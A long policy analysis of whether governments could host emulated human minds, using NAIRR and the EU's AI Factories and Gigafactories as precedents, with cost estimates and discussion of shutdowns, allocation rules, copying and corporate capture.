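No government hosts emulated people, but several give researchers and companies time on powerful computers, and these programmes are the closest existing precedents for a public host. The United States has the National AI Research Resource, and the European Union has its AI Factories and plans to add much larger AI Gigafactories. Officials designed these programmes for people who train or use AI models and don't need the compute to stay alive. But any government that wants a lot of compute for public use has to decide whether to buy machines or only time on them, and the EU has lately moved from buying machines to buying time.

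### The National AI Research Resource

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research, launched the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) as a pilot in January 2024. NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource*, which invites bids to run the programme, counts 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners. The private partners include Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft, according to Government Executive's *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure*.

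NAIRR pools resources that belong to other organisations. Besides government supercomputers and donated cloud credits, partners supply datasets, software, AI models and technical help. Cloud credits are prepaid balances that researchers can spend on using a company's machines. The company keeps the hardware, and donating credits one year doesn't oblige it to donate more the next.

Researchers and teachers have to request these resources from the programme's administrators. The time goes to projects in fields such as agriculture, drug discovery and cybersecurity. When a project ends, its team can usually save the results and carry on elsewhere, but an emulated resident would need the same compute every day for as long as they lived.

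The programme is small but growing. NSF had connected a little over 400 research teams to resources when it invited bids to operate the programme, and in September 2026 it counted more than 800 projects. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026), an announcement by the San Diego Supercomputer Center, reports about 900 research teams and educators over two and a half years, or roughly one a day nationwide.

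The San Diego centre, part of the University of California, won the operating job on 1 September 2026 and will share the work with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. Bruch puts the award at $35 million over five years. The money pays mostly for coordination. The new operations centre will run a single web portal, train and support users, and deal with the agencies, universities and companies that supply the machines. Bruch says the national strategy is to "integrate leading existing capabilities rather than build isolated infrastructure". Some of the computing will come from a large facility that NSF funds separately and the Texas centre leads.

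Users will get a forum and other ways to give feedback. They would probably count as authorized users in Schlager and Ostrom's bundle of rights, because they can comment on the rules but the operations centre and NSF decide them. NSF oversees the award through a management office that may include people from the partner agencies.

NAIRR's legal status is weak. MeriTalk, which covers government technology, reports that NAIRR still had no permanent status and that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 to establish it formally. The pilot was due to expire in January 2026. Government Executive describes it as becoming a permanent part of NSF's infrastructure, but this depends on the agency's plans and a five-year award. A later administration could drop the plans without repealing a law.

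NSF has ended commitments early before. Starting in April 2025, it terminated many research grants after the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, judged that they focused too much on diversity, equity and inclusion. Some funded work on detecting deepfakes. These were grants, not allotments of compute, but NSF also oversees NAIRR.

### EuroHPC and the AI Factories

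Europe's public machines come from the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC), an EU body in Luxembourg created in 2018. According to its slides for companies, *Info session AI Gigafactories* (2026), its governing board consists of the European Commission (the EU's executive), 38 participating states and three private members. EU programmes provide about €4.1 billion of EuroHPC's budget, and national governments match the EU's contribution.

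EuroHPC has deployed 12 supercomputers. Researchers, companies and public bodies can apply for time on them when it opens a call for access. In June 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's founding regulation so that it could also "acquire, upgrade and operate" AI Factories (European Commission, *Proposal for a Council Regulation on amending Council Regulation (EU) 2021/1173*, 2025). An AI Factory combines a supercomputer suited to AI with staff who help people use it, and small companies and start-ups get that help free. There are now 19 AI Factories in 16 countries and 13 smaller sites called antennas, with a reported total investment of €2.6 billion. EuroHPC's most powerful supercomputer, JUPITER in Germany, has a capacity of about 24,000 H100-equivalents.

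These machines are public in a fairly full sense. EuroHPC buys them together with the host country, each typically paying about half, and a national supercomputing centre houses and runs them. Depending on the machine, the owner is EuroHPC, the host country's institutions or both, which would matter to a resident if the owners disagreed about when to scrap the hardware. Whoever owns it, a company can't sell the machine, and if the operator did its job badly, the owners could keep the hardware and find another operator.

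AI Factories differ slightly from the government data centre described earlier, in which one state fills every role. The EU and a national government share the cost, and a centre with its own director and engineers operates the machine. A resident could lose their place if any of the three withdrew.

### The AI Gigafactories

The Commission wants larger facilities, called AI Gigafactories. In its 2025 proposal, it noted that even the best AI Factories would have no more than about 25,000 advanced chips, enough only for middle-sized AI models. A Gigafactory would have at least three or four times as many. A regulation that allows EuroHPC to support Gigafactories came into force in January 2026, and on 30 July EuroHPC invited companies to bid for up to seven.

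The bidders are consortia, which may include companies, public bodies and investors. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) makes the winners responsible for building and operating the sites. The EU and national governments are expected to provide up to €10 billion and private investors another €20 billion, according to Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website. The public part has shrunk from an originally planned €20 billion, according to *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard* in the Czech newspaper e15.

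No consortium has yet won a bid to build an AI gigafactory. In 2025 the Commission asked for expressions of interest. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, told journalists in Lisbon that she had expected four or five and received 77 projects for 60 locations, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). An expression of interest costs little, but a bid requires billions of euros and a written promise of money from a national government. Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October that Brussels had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December after receiving no bids.

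On 5 November EuroHPC delayed the process further by extending the deadline for medium-sized sites to 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budgets. It kept the 3 December deadline for large sites. Anyone who had already drafted or submitted a bid had to enter it again for technical reasons. El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*, an undated Spanish news report, instead gives 30 December for the large sites, but EuroHPC's notice does not confirm this. Virkkunen called the delays very regrettable and hoped that projects could start within a year. A winning consortium then has up to 18 months to open its site.

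### What the public money buys

EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) estimates that each gigafactory site will cost at least €4–5 billion to set up. EuroHPC JU aims to select four medium-sized sites and three large ones, each of which would grow in two phases.

| | Medium-sized site | Large site |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum size in phase 1 | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
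| Minimum size in phase 2 | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU money in phase 1 | €100 million | €200 million |
| Further EU money in phase 2 | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |

National governments must at least match the EU funding. Even a full medium-sized site might hold only two to seven emulations, based on the estimates in the memo on emulation costs.

The EU's share can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing hardware. If the hardware for a large site costs €3 billion, the EU can spend up to €510 million and governments would spend about the same, leaving the consortium to find nearly €2 billion, plus the cost of the building, the electricity and the staff. The consortium has to find all the money at first, because the EU and governments pay only once the site is working, in instalments over five years.

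Only a fifth of the EU's planned €5 billion is committed. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028, which governments are still negotiating. *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’* (Stan, 2026) describes a €30 billion plan with only about €1 billion committed.

In return, public bodies get computing time. The regulation would also have allowed them to help pay for the hardware directly. Before the call, EuroHPC JU told bidders that each consortium could choose either method, but the tender kept only the purchase of time. Direct payment would have bought a share of the site's capacity for five years, so the public would have been something like a customer either way. But paying upfront would have exposed taxpayers to more of the risk that a site never opened.

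How much of a site the public can use depends on the prices the consortium offers, and the scoring rewards low prices. The time comes as a package of managed services, of which 50 to 60 per cent is access to machines with the software AI developers need. The rest is access to finished AI models and tools, such as a translation service. An emulation would have no use for a translation service it didn't ask for, so a good part of the present package would be wasted on it. Public buyers can change the mix in later contracts.

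The machine will run public work alongside that of commercial customers. If a public body needs a large part of the machine at once, for instance to train a very large model, the operator only has to make its best efforts to provide it, by agreement. A two-day delay may annoy a researcher waiting to start a job, but it would leave a resident paused for those two days or running slowly on whatever was free.

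National authorities decide how to use their own compute hours. The slides, which EuroHPC marked as preliminary, let public buyers allocate time to users, resell it or sublicense it. A ministry could give its hours to a university, or sell them to a bank when money was short. Nobody designed this rule for emulated minds, and a host could hardly run them under it unless a law stopped the ministry from selling the hours they needed to keep running.

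### Who may control a Gigafactory

The tender requires the lead member of each consortium, the coordinator, to be an organisation that Europeans control. The company that hosts the site must be established in an EU country, and the machines must be located in the EU. Staff of the coordinator or host must do the critical technical work inside the EU, and nobody may subcontract core operations or data processing to a company established outside it.

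To determine who controls a company, EuroHPC looks at share ownership, vetoes, the right to appoint directors, and dependence on a particular supplier or lender. A firm owned entirely by Europeans could fail the test if it owed a foreign bank so much that the bank could influence its strategy. Companies from other rich democracies can still join a consortium, and an American firm could supply technology or capital to a consortium but would not be allowed to lead it.

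The rules are looser for customers. A consortium may rent large blocks of capacity to "hyperscalers", the few companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, that run cloud services on an enormous scale. These customers can run their own services on that capacity without meeting the conditions on European control, although EuroHPC still requires the site to screen their users. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), an opinion piece from a European think tank, argues that the customers most likely to make such large sites profitable are the companies whose dominance the EU is trying to reduce. This is a forecast, since nobody knows yet who will rent the space, but the tender states that specialised cloud providers are expected to help the sites become viable in their first phase.

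A Public Governance Body will supervise each site. According to the slides, it will have one representative from the Commission, one from each national authority that buys time, and none from the users. Its approval is needed for a substantial change in who controls the site, a significant change in the site's purpose, or an access agreement with a foreign organisation that might threaten European interests. It can also ask about planned changes, and will monitor the consortium's finances and the kinds of people who use the machines.

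This gives governments a veto over the structure of the business but not over its daily running. They could stop the sale of a site to an unsuitable buyer, though they would find it much harder to notice that an engineer had copied one customer's files. The operator must keep backups, protect the site and prevent unauthorised access, but its own staff would do all of this.

Governments and national development banks may also invest. El Derecho lists the Spanish government and the regional government of Catalonia as members of Spain's consortium, alongside Banco Santander, the construction group ACS, Telefónica and Multiverse Computing. The state might then be a part-owner, customer and supervisor of the same consortium. EU officials tried to keep at least the choice of winners separate from these roles, and EuroHPC has promised bidders that national governments will have no part in evaluating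 the bids.

### If the operator is sold or fails

If a foreign company wants to buy the firm that runs a Gigafactory, the consortium must immediately report the proposed change of ownership to EuroHPC, and the Public Governance Body can refuse to approve it. If the firm nevertheless comes under the control of a country that the eligibility rules exclude, EuroHPC may have to terminate the contract.

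Ending the contract protects European money and perhaps European secrets, but it does little for the people using the public hours. The new owner would keep the machines, and the public would lose the right to use them. That would be a nuisance for a researcher, but an emulated mind living on the machines would have to move elsewhere before the contract ended. If the Public Governance Body instead approved a sale to another European company, users could stay where they were, but under a host they hadn't chosen.

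Bankruptcy is a more ordinary danger for a site with several billion euros of hardware that loses value quickly. To guard against it, the tender requires bidders to have an average yearly turnover above €200 million, and financial experts examine their business plans. Companies that bid together are each liable for the whole contract. But EuroHPC prefers them to set up a special purpose vehicle, a new company that exists only for the project, and lists lower risk for them as one of the advantages. If such a company fails, its owners normally lose only what they put in.

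According to the slides, nobody may move the chips elsewhere without EuroHPC's explicit agreement. That should make it harder for an owner in trouble to sell the best hardware, though insolvency law would decide whether the rule also binds a creditor. Because the consortium claims payment each quarter for services it has already delivered, taxpayers would not lose much money if the site closed. But they would have no computer, whereas a state that owns its computer keeps it even if the company running it goes bankrupt.

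According to EuroHPC's earlier answers to bidders, consortia that open a site and then fail to expand it as promised could face penalties or lose the contract. This is a sensible way to deter delays, but it would do little to protect an emulated mind running there, which would be better off on an unfinished site than on none.

### American chips

American companies will probably supply the chips for the European sites, whoever owns them. The Commission has signed letters of intent with AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to give consortia access to hardware. The EU relies on other countries for over 80 per cent of its key digital products, services and infrastructure, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform. EuroHPC even measures the sites' size in H100-equivalents, though it says this is only a yardstick and bidders should install newer chips.

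Under the tender, each site should have a European software system within four years of opening. For hardware, the tender only encourages bidders to add European chips in the second phase, if these are good enough. Its general rules call for sites that are immune from unauthorised interference under foreign law, yet the slides require a consortium that buys American chips to comply with any restrictions the United States places on their use. A site probably could not fully meet both demands, and such restrictions might let a future American government influence who can use a European machine.

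### How much the programmes own

The programmes combine the four roles in hosting differently, and two of them do so differently for separate parts of the same service.

| Programme | Owner | Operator | Payer | Who allots the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, public machines | Federal agencies and universities | Federal laboratories and universities | Federal agencies | NAIRR administrators |
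| NAIRR, donated credits | Companies | Companies | Companies | NAIRR administrators, within what companies give |
| AI Factories | EuroHPC, host countries or both | National supercomputing centres | EU and host countries | EuroHPC and host countries |
| AI Gigafactories, public hours | Consortium | Consortium | EU and national governments | EuroHPC and national authorities |
| AI Gigafactories, other hours | Consortium | Consortium | Commercial customers | Consortium, with screening of users |

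The NAIRR programme owns very little beyond its web portal. The public machines its users share existed before it or have separate funding. These machines and the companies' machines would keep running without it.

The AI Factories are the strongest example of public ownership in these programmes. At full size, the seven planned Gigafactories would together have at least 600,000 H100-equivalents, 25 times JUPITER's capacity, but EuroHPC would own none of them. Governments would own a share only where they had invested in a consortium, as Spain may do.

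Cost explains most of the change. A single Gigafactory would need more money than governments and the EU have put into all 19 AI Factories, and the tender limits the public's role to being a "strategic anchor customer", meaning a large, reliable buyer whose promise to buy helps attract private investors. Some of those investors might have gone ahead anyway. The Czech company České Radiokomunikace is already building a data centre near Prague, which e15 reports will operate whether or not it wins EU support.

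Buying time also suits a public body that wants a lot of compute for a few years without being left with old chips. But when the five-year contract ends, the consortium keeps the machines, and the public has to sign a new contract or lose access.

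## Housing emulations permanently on public machines

Public computing programmes lend machines to people for a few months or years. A public host would have to keep each resident running for decades, on hardware that wears out much sooner. EuroHPC JU gives five years as the usual period for writing off such equipment. At that rate, a resident who lived for another forty years would need eight machines, one after another, and a government would have to fund each one.

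### Where research computing stops being a guide

Administrators can promise time on a public supercomputer to far more people than it could serve at once, because each research team leaves when its project ends. Emulated residents would have no set end date, so if five of them filled a machine, the host couldn't take a sixth until one died, moved away or agreed to stop running.

Supercomputer centres also routinely interrupt jobs. Many stop any job after a day or two so that others get a turn, and the program saves its state to disk so that it can resume later. Hardware failures cause more interruptions, because in a machine with 20,000 chips some will fail in any given week. A climate model that restarts from its last save can recompute the lost results without harm. A resident who restarts from the last save loses every memory formed since then, which could include a reconciliation with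 their brother that he still remembers.

A resident emulation is both the user and the program, so a pause prevents the person with the most reason to object from doing so, and cuts them off from everyone they know. A researcher whose job is paused loses time, but can write up other work and complain to the help desk. Bostrom and Shulman liken becoming an emulation to regaining consciousness after a coma, and waking from a pause would be similar. Hospitals expect coma patients to be unable to speak for themselves, but a computing centre's help desk and user committees are set up for users who are still awake when the service stops.

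### What one resident would cost

The memo on emulation costs allows 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents for each resident, nearly all of them for memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses, and for each one the computer has to store which neurons it joins, how strong it is and how recent activity has changed it. The memo puts the total at about 3.5 petabytes, or 3.5 million gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, so one brain would fill about 44,000 chips, which the memo rounds to 40,000.

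The arithmetic alone needs far fewer chips. A typical neuron fires about once a second, while the simulation's clock ticks 10,000 times a second. If the software updates a connection only when a signal arrives, the memo's figures imply that about 5,000 chips could do all the processing. The rest would be needed mainly for their memory.

The memo's lower estimates of 20,000 and 10,000 chips assume that the host deletes many of the weakest connections, which, according to the memo, nobody has validated for detailed brain simulations. A host short of money would therefore have a reason to delete connections in its residents' brains.

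At $2 an hour for each chip, the memo's assumed rental price, the costs come out as follows.

| Estimate | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour | Cost per year | Residents on 100,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10,000 | $20,000 | $175 million | 10 |
| Central | 20,000 | $40,000 | $350 million | 5 |
| High | 40,000 | $80,000 | $701 million | 2 |

On the central estimate, EuroHPC's supercomputer JUPITER could house one emulation, with little capacity left for researchers. The number of American researchers who rely on such machines and the cost of the hardware are already growing faster than public investment, according to the National Academies' *NSF Cyberinfrastructure in an Age of Change and Challenge*. The EU's public budget for its AI Gigafactories is up to €10 billion, or $11.5 billion according to eWeek's *EU Launches €10B Public Funding Push for Seven AI Gigafactories*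 (2026), which would pay to run one emulation for about 33 years.

A state that bought its own machine could probably pay less than the rental price. Zanichelli and colleagues put the typical cost of a leading supercomputer at $600 million. El Capitan, one of the largest and owned by the US government, has about 5.4 petabytes of fast memory, enough for two residents on the central estimate. If a $600 million machine housed two residents for five years, it would cost $60 million a year for each of them, before electricity and staff. Renting suits a researcher who needs a machine for one project, but a permanent resident needs one indefinitely. On cost alone, the EU's move from buying machines to buying time on them would be a poor model for hosting.

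These figures are shaky. The chip counts come from appendices that the memo's author says Claude mostly wrote, and the author calls them rough. The memo takes many of its inputs from Zanichelli and colleagues, who are much less confident. They call hardware requirements "radically uncertain" and cite a 2008 range of 10^15 to 10^30 operations a second, because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. They also estimate that the brain has 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses, with about 164 trillion in the neocortex alone. At 1,000 trillion, the memo's chip counts would be nearly six times higher.

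Both of Zanichelli and colleagues' scenarios leave out the long-term changes to connections that lasting memories depend on. The memo adds these changes, which roughly doubles the memory needed for each connection. Its chip estimate relies on software that updates connections only when signals arrive. Zanichelli and colleagues expect big savings from this, but they note that few simulation tools support it and that the gains shrink in dense, highly active networks. Without it, the memo's estimate rises to between 400,000 and a million chips, and Europe's €10 billion would keep one resident running for roughly eight to twenty months.

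Hardware may also become much cheaper before anyone needs it to house emulations. The memory of the largest supercomputers grew about 540-fold between 2004 and 2024, based on the two machines that Zanichelli and colleagues compare. If it grew as much again by the mid-2040s, the largest machine could hold more than a thousand resident emulations, although it may also cost more.

In *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, Sandberg (2014) generated 100,000 random scenarios for how emulation might arrive. When computing power was the last obstacle, the hardware for one emulation initially cost between $1 million and $1 billion. When the last obstacle was scanning or neuroscience, hardware had sometimes become so cheap that $1 million could run thousands of emulations, and in extreme cases billions. Sandberg based the model largely on his own guesses and advised readers to take its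 predictions with "a great deal of salt". Still, a public host might have to ration a handful of places or cope with more residents than planned, depending on which obstacle is overcome last.

### Matching a brain's abilities and copying a person

Discussions of brains and computers often cite a much smaller figure, the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 estimate that 10^15 operations a second would probably be enough to match the human brain. An H100 can do about 67 trillion operations a second of the kind that brain simulation needs, so about 15 chips would be enough. They would cost $263,000 a year, less than a thousandth of the central estimate for an emulation, and a government could afford a great many residents at that price.

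But Carlsmith was asking how much processing a machine would need to do the brain's tasks as well as the brain does, given the right software. A program could meet that standard by holding conversations, recognizing faces and planning journeys as well as people do, without being a particular person or having that person's memories.

Fifteen H100s have 1.2 terabytes of memory in total, about one bit for every 18 synapses in a human brain. Even if one byte were enough for each synapse, storing a brain would take more than 2,000 chips. Fifteen chips couldn't hold what makes someone different from other people unless most of the details of their connections turn out not to matter.

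*The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) estimates a brain's processing and memory separately, at 10^16 operations a second (with a range from 10^15 to 10^17) and about a petabyte. The processing would need about 150 H100s and the memory 12,500, which falls within the memo's range. The paper also states that its "brain-equivalents" are a reference unit and don't imply that this much compute would reproduce a human mind.

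Someone might shrink an emulation by training a smaller neural network to imitate it. According to the memo, this might work for the next few seconds of a person's behaviour, but it is much less certain to work for how their beliefs and memories would develop over months or years. The result would probably be a simulation, not an emulation. A ministry with a $350 million annual bill would be tempted to use it anyway. The replacement would tell the family that it felt fine, and they might have no way of knowing that it wasn't the person they had entrusted to the host.

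### When public money stops

Public funding for science sometimes stops for a few weeks. In autumn 2025 the US Congress failed to pass a budget, and much of the federal government closed for 43 days, according to Eos' *Partial Shutdown Over DHS Funding Ensnares Education, Health*. The American Institute of Physics reported that many agencies let researchers keep spending money they had already received, but stopped reviewing proposals, making awards and sending out new funds. Contractors run most of the Energy Department's laboratories, and the government pays them in large instalments, so those laboratories could keep operating until the last instalment ran out.

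NSF planned to send home about 80 per cent of its staff during the shutdown. Under its *Assistance and Contract-Related Policy and Systems Issues During a Lapse in Appropriations*, NSF can't add money to an award during a shutdown and makes payments only intermittently. A computing centre with money left in its award could therefore have kept its machines on, but one whose award ran out in the second week would have had to find money elsewhere.

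On the central estimate, running one resident for 43 days costs $41 million, so the host of a site with five residents would need $206 million in reserve to get through a shutdown of that length.

Some public computers had better protection. AIP reported that the federal weather agency, NOAA, had made exceptions so that its supercomputing staff could keep working. Most of the staff NSF kept on were there for activities that protect life and property, such as its polar operations. A public host could ask for the same treatment, but a government that regarded the emulations as software might still send the engineers home. The host's case would be much stronger if the law counted its residents as lives.

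Officials also changed the rules during the shutdown. NSF had told institutions building large research facilities that they could continue for up to 30 days. On 24 October, six days before the limit, NSF (2025) wrote that work should continue past it wherever money remained. A construction manager can work with six days' notice, but a resident emulation would have spent most of the month not knowing whether it would be running in November.

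The shutdown delayed NSF's reviews even after the agency reopened on 13 November. NSF (2025) expected its review panels to resume three to four weeks after reopening and warned that some postponed panels would never meet. If a resident had been paused when the shutdown began, and its place had depended on one of those panels, the pause would have lasted at least nine or ten weeks.

Which department runs the machine can matter as much as how long a government shutdown lasts. During the 35-day shutdown of 2018–19, the Energy Department had already secured its budget, while NSF had to close (Trader 2019, *Assessing Government Shutdown’s Impact on HPC*). Two emulations with identical rights could have fared differently if one lived on an Energy Department machine and the other on an NSF machine.

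Congress can protect a service by funding it years ahead. Another partial shutdown closed much of the Department of Homeland Security for a few days from 31 January 2026, but Eos reported that the department's immigration enforcement agency would keep operating with money from a law passed in 2025. Legislators could fund resident emulations the same way, but at today's prices, running one resident for forty years would cost $14 billion, or somewhat less if the money earned interest.

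Pausing residents would be far cheaper than running them. The memo puts the price of cloud storage at about $20 per terabyte per month, so storing a resident's two petabytes would cost $40,000 a month, the same as running the resident for one hour. A minister looking for savings could pause every resident, cut the bill by more than 99 per cent and truthfully say that nobody had been deleted. Nothing would then force the government to restart them.

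A public machine can also change operators while keeping its funding. In February 2026 NSF announced that another operator would take over Derecho, a supercomputer in Wyoming run by the National Center for Atmospheric Research. Niiler (2026) reported in *Climate supercomputer is getting new bosses. It’s not clear who* that about 2,000 scientists use the machine, and that some didn't know whether they would keep their access. Freedman (2026) reported in *Trump admin is pulling supercomputers out of key weather and climate research* that the centre's director told his staff he knew neither the new operator nor the timetable. The White House wanted to break up the centre, which it regards as a source of climate alarmism, and some Colorado officials saw the move as retaliation against their governor. NSF said it was working to ensure continuity.

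The scientists could at least copy their data and look for another computer, but emulated residents in the same position would be waiting for an unnamed organisation to gain access to all their memories.

### Who gets a place

With so few places, a public host would have to turn most people away. It would need one rule for who gets in and another for who may stay. Research programmes can use the same procedure for both because a team that wants more time can apply again, whereas a resident who had to reapply would be asking to go on living.

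Hospitals have faced a similar problem. In the early 1960s, a committee in Seattle chose which kidney patients would get its few places on dialysis, considering factors such as their jobs and family lives. In 1972, Congress extended Medicare, the public health insurance programme, to cover dialysis for nearly everyone who needed it, so patients no longer had to convince a committee that they deserved treatment. The table compares how much discretion five possible rules would leave a host.

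| Rule | Who gets to run | Host's discretion | Effect of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit review | Applicants whom a panel rates highest | Wide, because the panel interprets "merit" | Copies can apply with the same record |
| Lottery | Winners of a random draw | Narrow, once the host has fixed who may enter | Each copy gets a ticket |
| Payment | Anyone who pays the posted price | Narrow if the price is fixed, wide if the host can raise it at will | The copier pays for each copy |
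| Equal entitlement | Everyone, by law | Narrow over individuals, though the government sets the budget | Each copy gains a place |
| Time-sharing | Everyone, in turns | Wide if the host sets the timetable, narrow if the rota is fixed | Each copy takes time from the others |

Merit review suits research because reviewers can judge whether a project is likely to produce something useful. If a panel had to judge people every three years, residents would soon learn to avoid offending anyone who might sit on it. The danger is much smaller if the panel judges people when they first apply and has no say afterwards.

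A lottery leaves the host little room for favouritism if outsiders can check the draw. The draw, too, should happen only once. If the host held a new one every year and half the entrants won, a resident would have about one chance in a thousand of running for ten years without a break.

Payment also limits discretion, since a host that must take anyone who pays can't refuse a resident for their opinions. But hardly anyone can afford $350 million a year, and if the government pays for some people, it again needs a panel, a lottery or an entitlement to decide whom.

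Memory makes it awkward to fit more people onto a machine by time-sharing. Sandberg assumed that a slower emulation would need proportionally less computing power. That holds for processing, but a resident running at half speed still fills the same two petabytes of memory. A full machine therefore can't make room for a sixth resident by slowing down the other five. It has to save one resident to disk and load another, and each step would take about half an hour at a terabyte a second.

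Residents might give up little of their lives by taking turns, because the chips would have processing power to spare. The memo estimates that an emulation could run at up to about five times natural speed. Five residents could then share the space of one, each living nearly a full day in less than five hours and staying on disk the rest of the time. The cost would fall to about $70 million a year each. Nobody has tried running residents this way. The five would never be awake together, and a friend who telephoned would hear speech at five times the normal speed unless the host slowed the resident down for the call.

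Whoever set the timetable for running the emulations would also decide which of them were awake during a court hearing, an election or an inspector's visit. Requiring the residents' agreement to any change in the timetable would remove most of that power.

A host with very little discretion might admit people by lottery, let them stay without further review, and give a copy a place only when one became free. This would be fairer to residents than to those on the waiting list, who might be there for decades. It would also deny places to some people who badly needed them, which many voters would find hard to accept.

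### Copies and equal shares

An equal entitlement worked for dialysis partly because kidney patients can't duplicate themselves. If one of five residents on a full machine makes five copies of herself, each resident's share of the running time halves, but she and her copies together get 60 per cent of it. If the other four then make five copies each, there are thirty minds, and each runs for four hours a day. Each original resident and their copies are back to a fifth of the total running time.

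Garrett Hardin's herders ruined their pasture because each extra animal made its owner richer. A resident who copies herself, by contrast, reduces her own running time as well as everyone else's. She gains only if she cares about what her copies do, such as finishing her life's work or voting for her party. Many people might care about that, and a company that wanted cheap workers might persuade a resident to copy herself.

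If the law guaranteed every emulation a full-time place instead of an equal share, residents could copy themselves without losing anything, and taxpayers would cover the whole cost. A resident who doubled in number every week would become 1,024 people after ten weeks. Running them would cost about $359 billion a year at today's prices, some thirty times the public budget for Europe's Gigafactories. Cheaper hardware would only postpone the problem, because each halving of the price would allow one more week of doubling for the same money.

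Bostrom and Shulman reply that a universal safety net would need limits on reproduction "in the short run rather than the very long run". Human populations usually take decades to double, and children grow up to pay taxes, so a welfare state has time to adjust. A copy is an adult that immediately needs as much compute as the original, and at the memo's prices it would have little hope of earning enough to pay for that compute. Bostrom and Shulman offer their propositions very tentatively and don't work out what the limits should be.

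Copies could divide the original's entitlement between them, so that nobody would gain running time by copying. This rule is fairer than it first sounds, because someone who makes nine copies knows beforehand that each of the ten will get a tenth of the running time, and every copy would remember agreeing to this. But the rule would be unjust to copies that a thief or the host had made, because neither they nor the original had agreed to it.

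Alternatively, a resident might have to secure a place for a copy before making it. This would protect everyone already on the machine, but also give the host a say in who may reproduce. The host would have less discretion with a public waiting list than with a panel that judged each request on its merits.

Either rule needs a way to deal with people who break it. If a resident makes an illegal copy, deleting the copy would kill someone who has done nothing wrong since coming into existence. Giving it a place would reward the offence, and storing it would cost $40,000 a month indefinitely. Bostrom and Shulman hold that two minds with the same functions and experiences have the same moral status however they came to exist, but they accept that the law might limit the political power of illegally mass-produced copies to make such copying less attractive. Those limits may address the copies'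 voting power, but each copy would still need somewhere to run.

The rule would be harder to enforce against the host than against residents. A resident on a well-run public machine may be unable to copy herself without the host's help, while the host can copy anyone and keeps the official count.

Any limit would have to apply to running minds, not stored files, because residents need backups. Even then, it could affect people who had done nothing wrong. Suppose a flood cuts off a site, and the public host thinks a resident is lost and starts her backup elsewhere. A week later, engineers reach the building and find that the original has been running on emergency power. There are now two people with one entitlement, and neither chose to make a copy. A host could prepare for such accidents by keeping a place free, at a cost of $350 million a year.

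## Whether public hosting would prevent corporate capture

Capture happens when somebody steers an institution that ought to restrain them, or that ought to treat them like everybody else. A drug company might capture the agency that approves its drugs, for instance. The main reason to want public hosting is a more direct version of this worry, that companies would get hold of emulated people and run their lives for profit. Nobody seems to have published the argument in full, but it would go roughly like this:

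1. Private hosts would be few.
2. Residents could not easily leave them.
3. Profit would reward hosts for exploiting residents who can't leave.
4. A public host would have no such motive, so residents would be safer with one.

Claims about whether public hosting would prevent corporate capture are predictions about an industry that doesn't exist. The evidence for them comes mostly from cost estimates and from other services that governments have handed over to companies.

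### Few hosts and no easy way out

Hosting would probably start with very few companies. One resident needs about 20,000 H100-equivalents on the central estimate, and few firms have that many to spare. Nagar and Eaves describe a supply chain in which firms like Nvidia design the most advanced chips, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Corporation makes them, and firms like Microsoft and Amazon own the data centres, directly or indirectly. A small hosting company could rent machines from one of the data-centre owners, so residents might choose among a dozen brands that all depend on the same two or three owners.

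The claim that hosts would be few is much more likely to hold for the first ten residents than for the first ten million. If hardware became so cheap that a resident fitted into one cabinet, any town could run a host.

A resident's two petabytes would take about two days to send to another host over a line that carries 100 gigabits a second, so the size of the file wouldn't stop anyone from leaving. But the current host might refuse to send the file, or store it in a format that only its own software can read, and the resident might have no legal right to complain.

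JURIST's *Law, Artificial Intelligence, And Science Fiction* examines this problem through the Amazon comedy series *Upload*, in which a company called Horizen scans dying people and runs them in a digital afterlife. The hero, Nathan, accepts its terms of service on a hospital gurney. The law doesn't treat him as a person, so he can't take a job or sign a contract, and his girlfriend controls what he buys, wears and eats. She is Horizen's customer and Nathan is the product, and he may stop existing if she stops paying.

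The scholars think that California law would uphold such terms unless a court found them overly harsh or one-sided, and a court that didn't regard Nathan as a person would not find his treatment harsh. They also cite a 2020 case in which a Chinese court gave the technology company Tencent the rights to stories written by its Dreamwriter program. A host could claim the rights to a resident's novel on the same grounds. A comedy is not evidence of how companies will behave, but the gap in the law is real, because legislators have not yet had any reason to give emulated people rights.

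Governments could limit corporate capture without owning any computers. Phone companies in many countries must let customers take their number to a competitor, and a similar law could require hosts to release a resident's current state in a format that other hosts can run. If that worked, the case for public hosting would be much weaker. But residents would still need another host with the capacity to run them, and such a law wouldn't provide one.

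### Where the money would be

At the estimated prices, a host would lose money on the kind of exploitation people tend to imagine, forced labour in which the host copies an engineer a thousand times and rents out the copies. A copy costs $40,000 an hour to run, so even at five times natural speed, each hour of work would cost a client $8,000, far more than hiring a living engineer.

With the first residents, the easier way for a host to profit would be to overcharge for running them. Each costs about $350 million a year to run, and a host that charges the full price while spending less keeps the difference. Deleting a resident's weakest connections might save it $175 million a year. A host could also raise the price, since a family that has already had a relative's brain sliced up would probably pay a great deal more to keep that person running.

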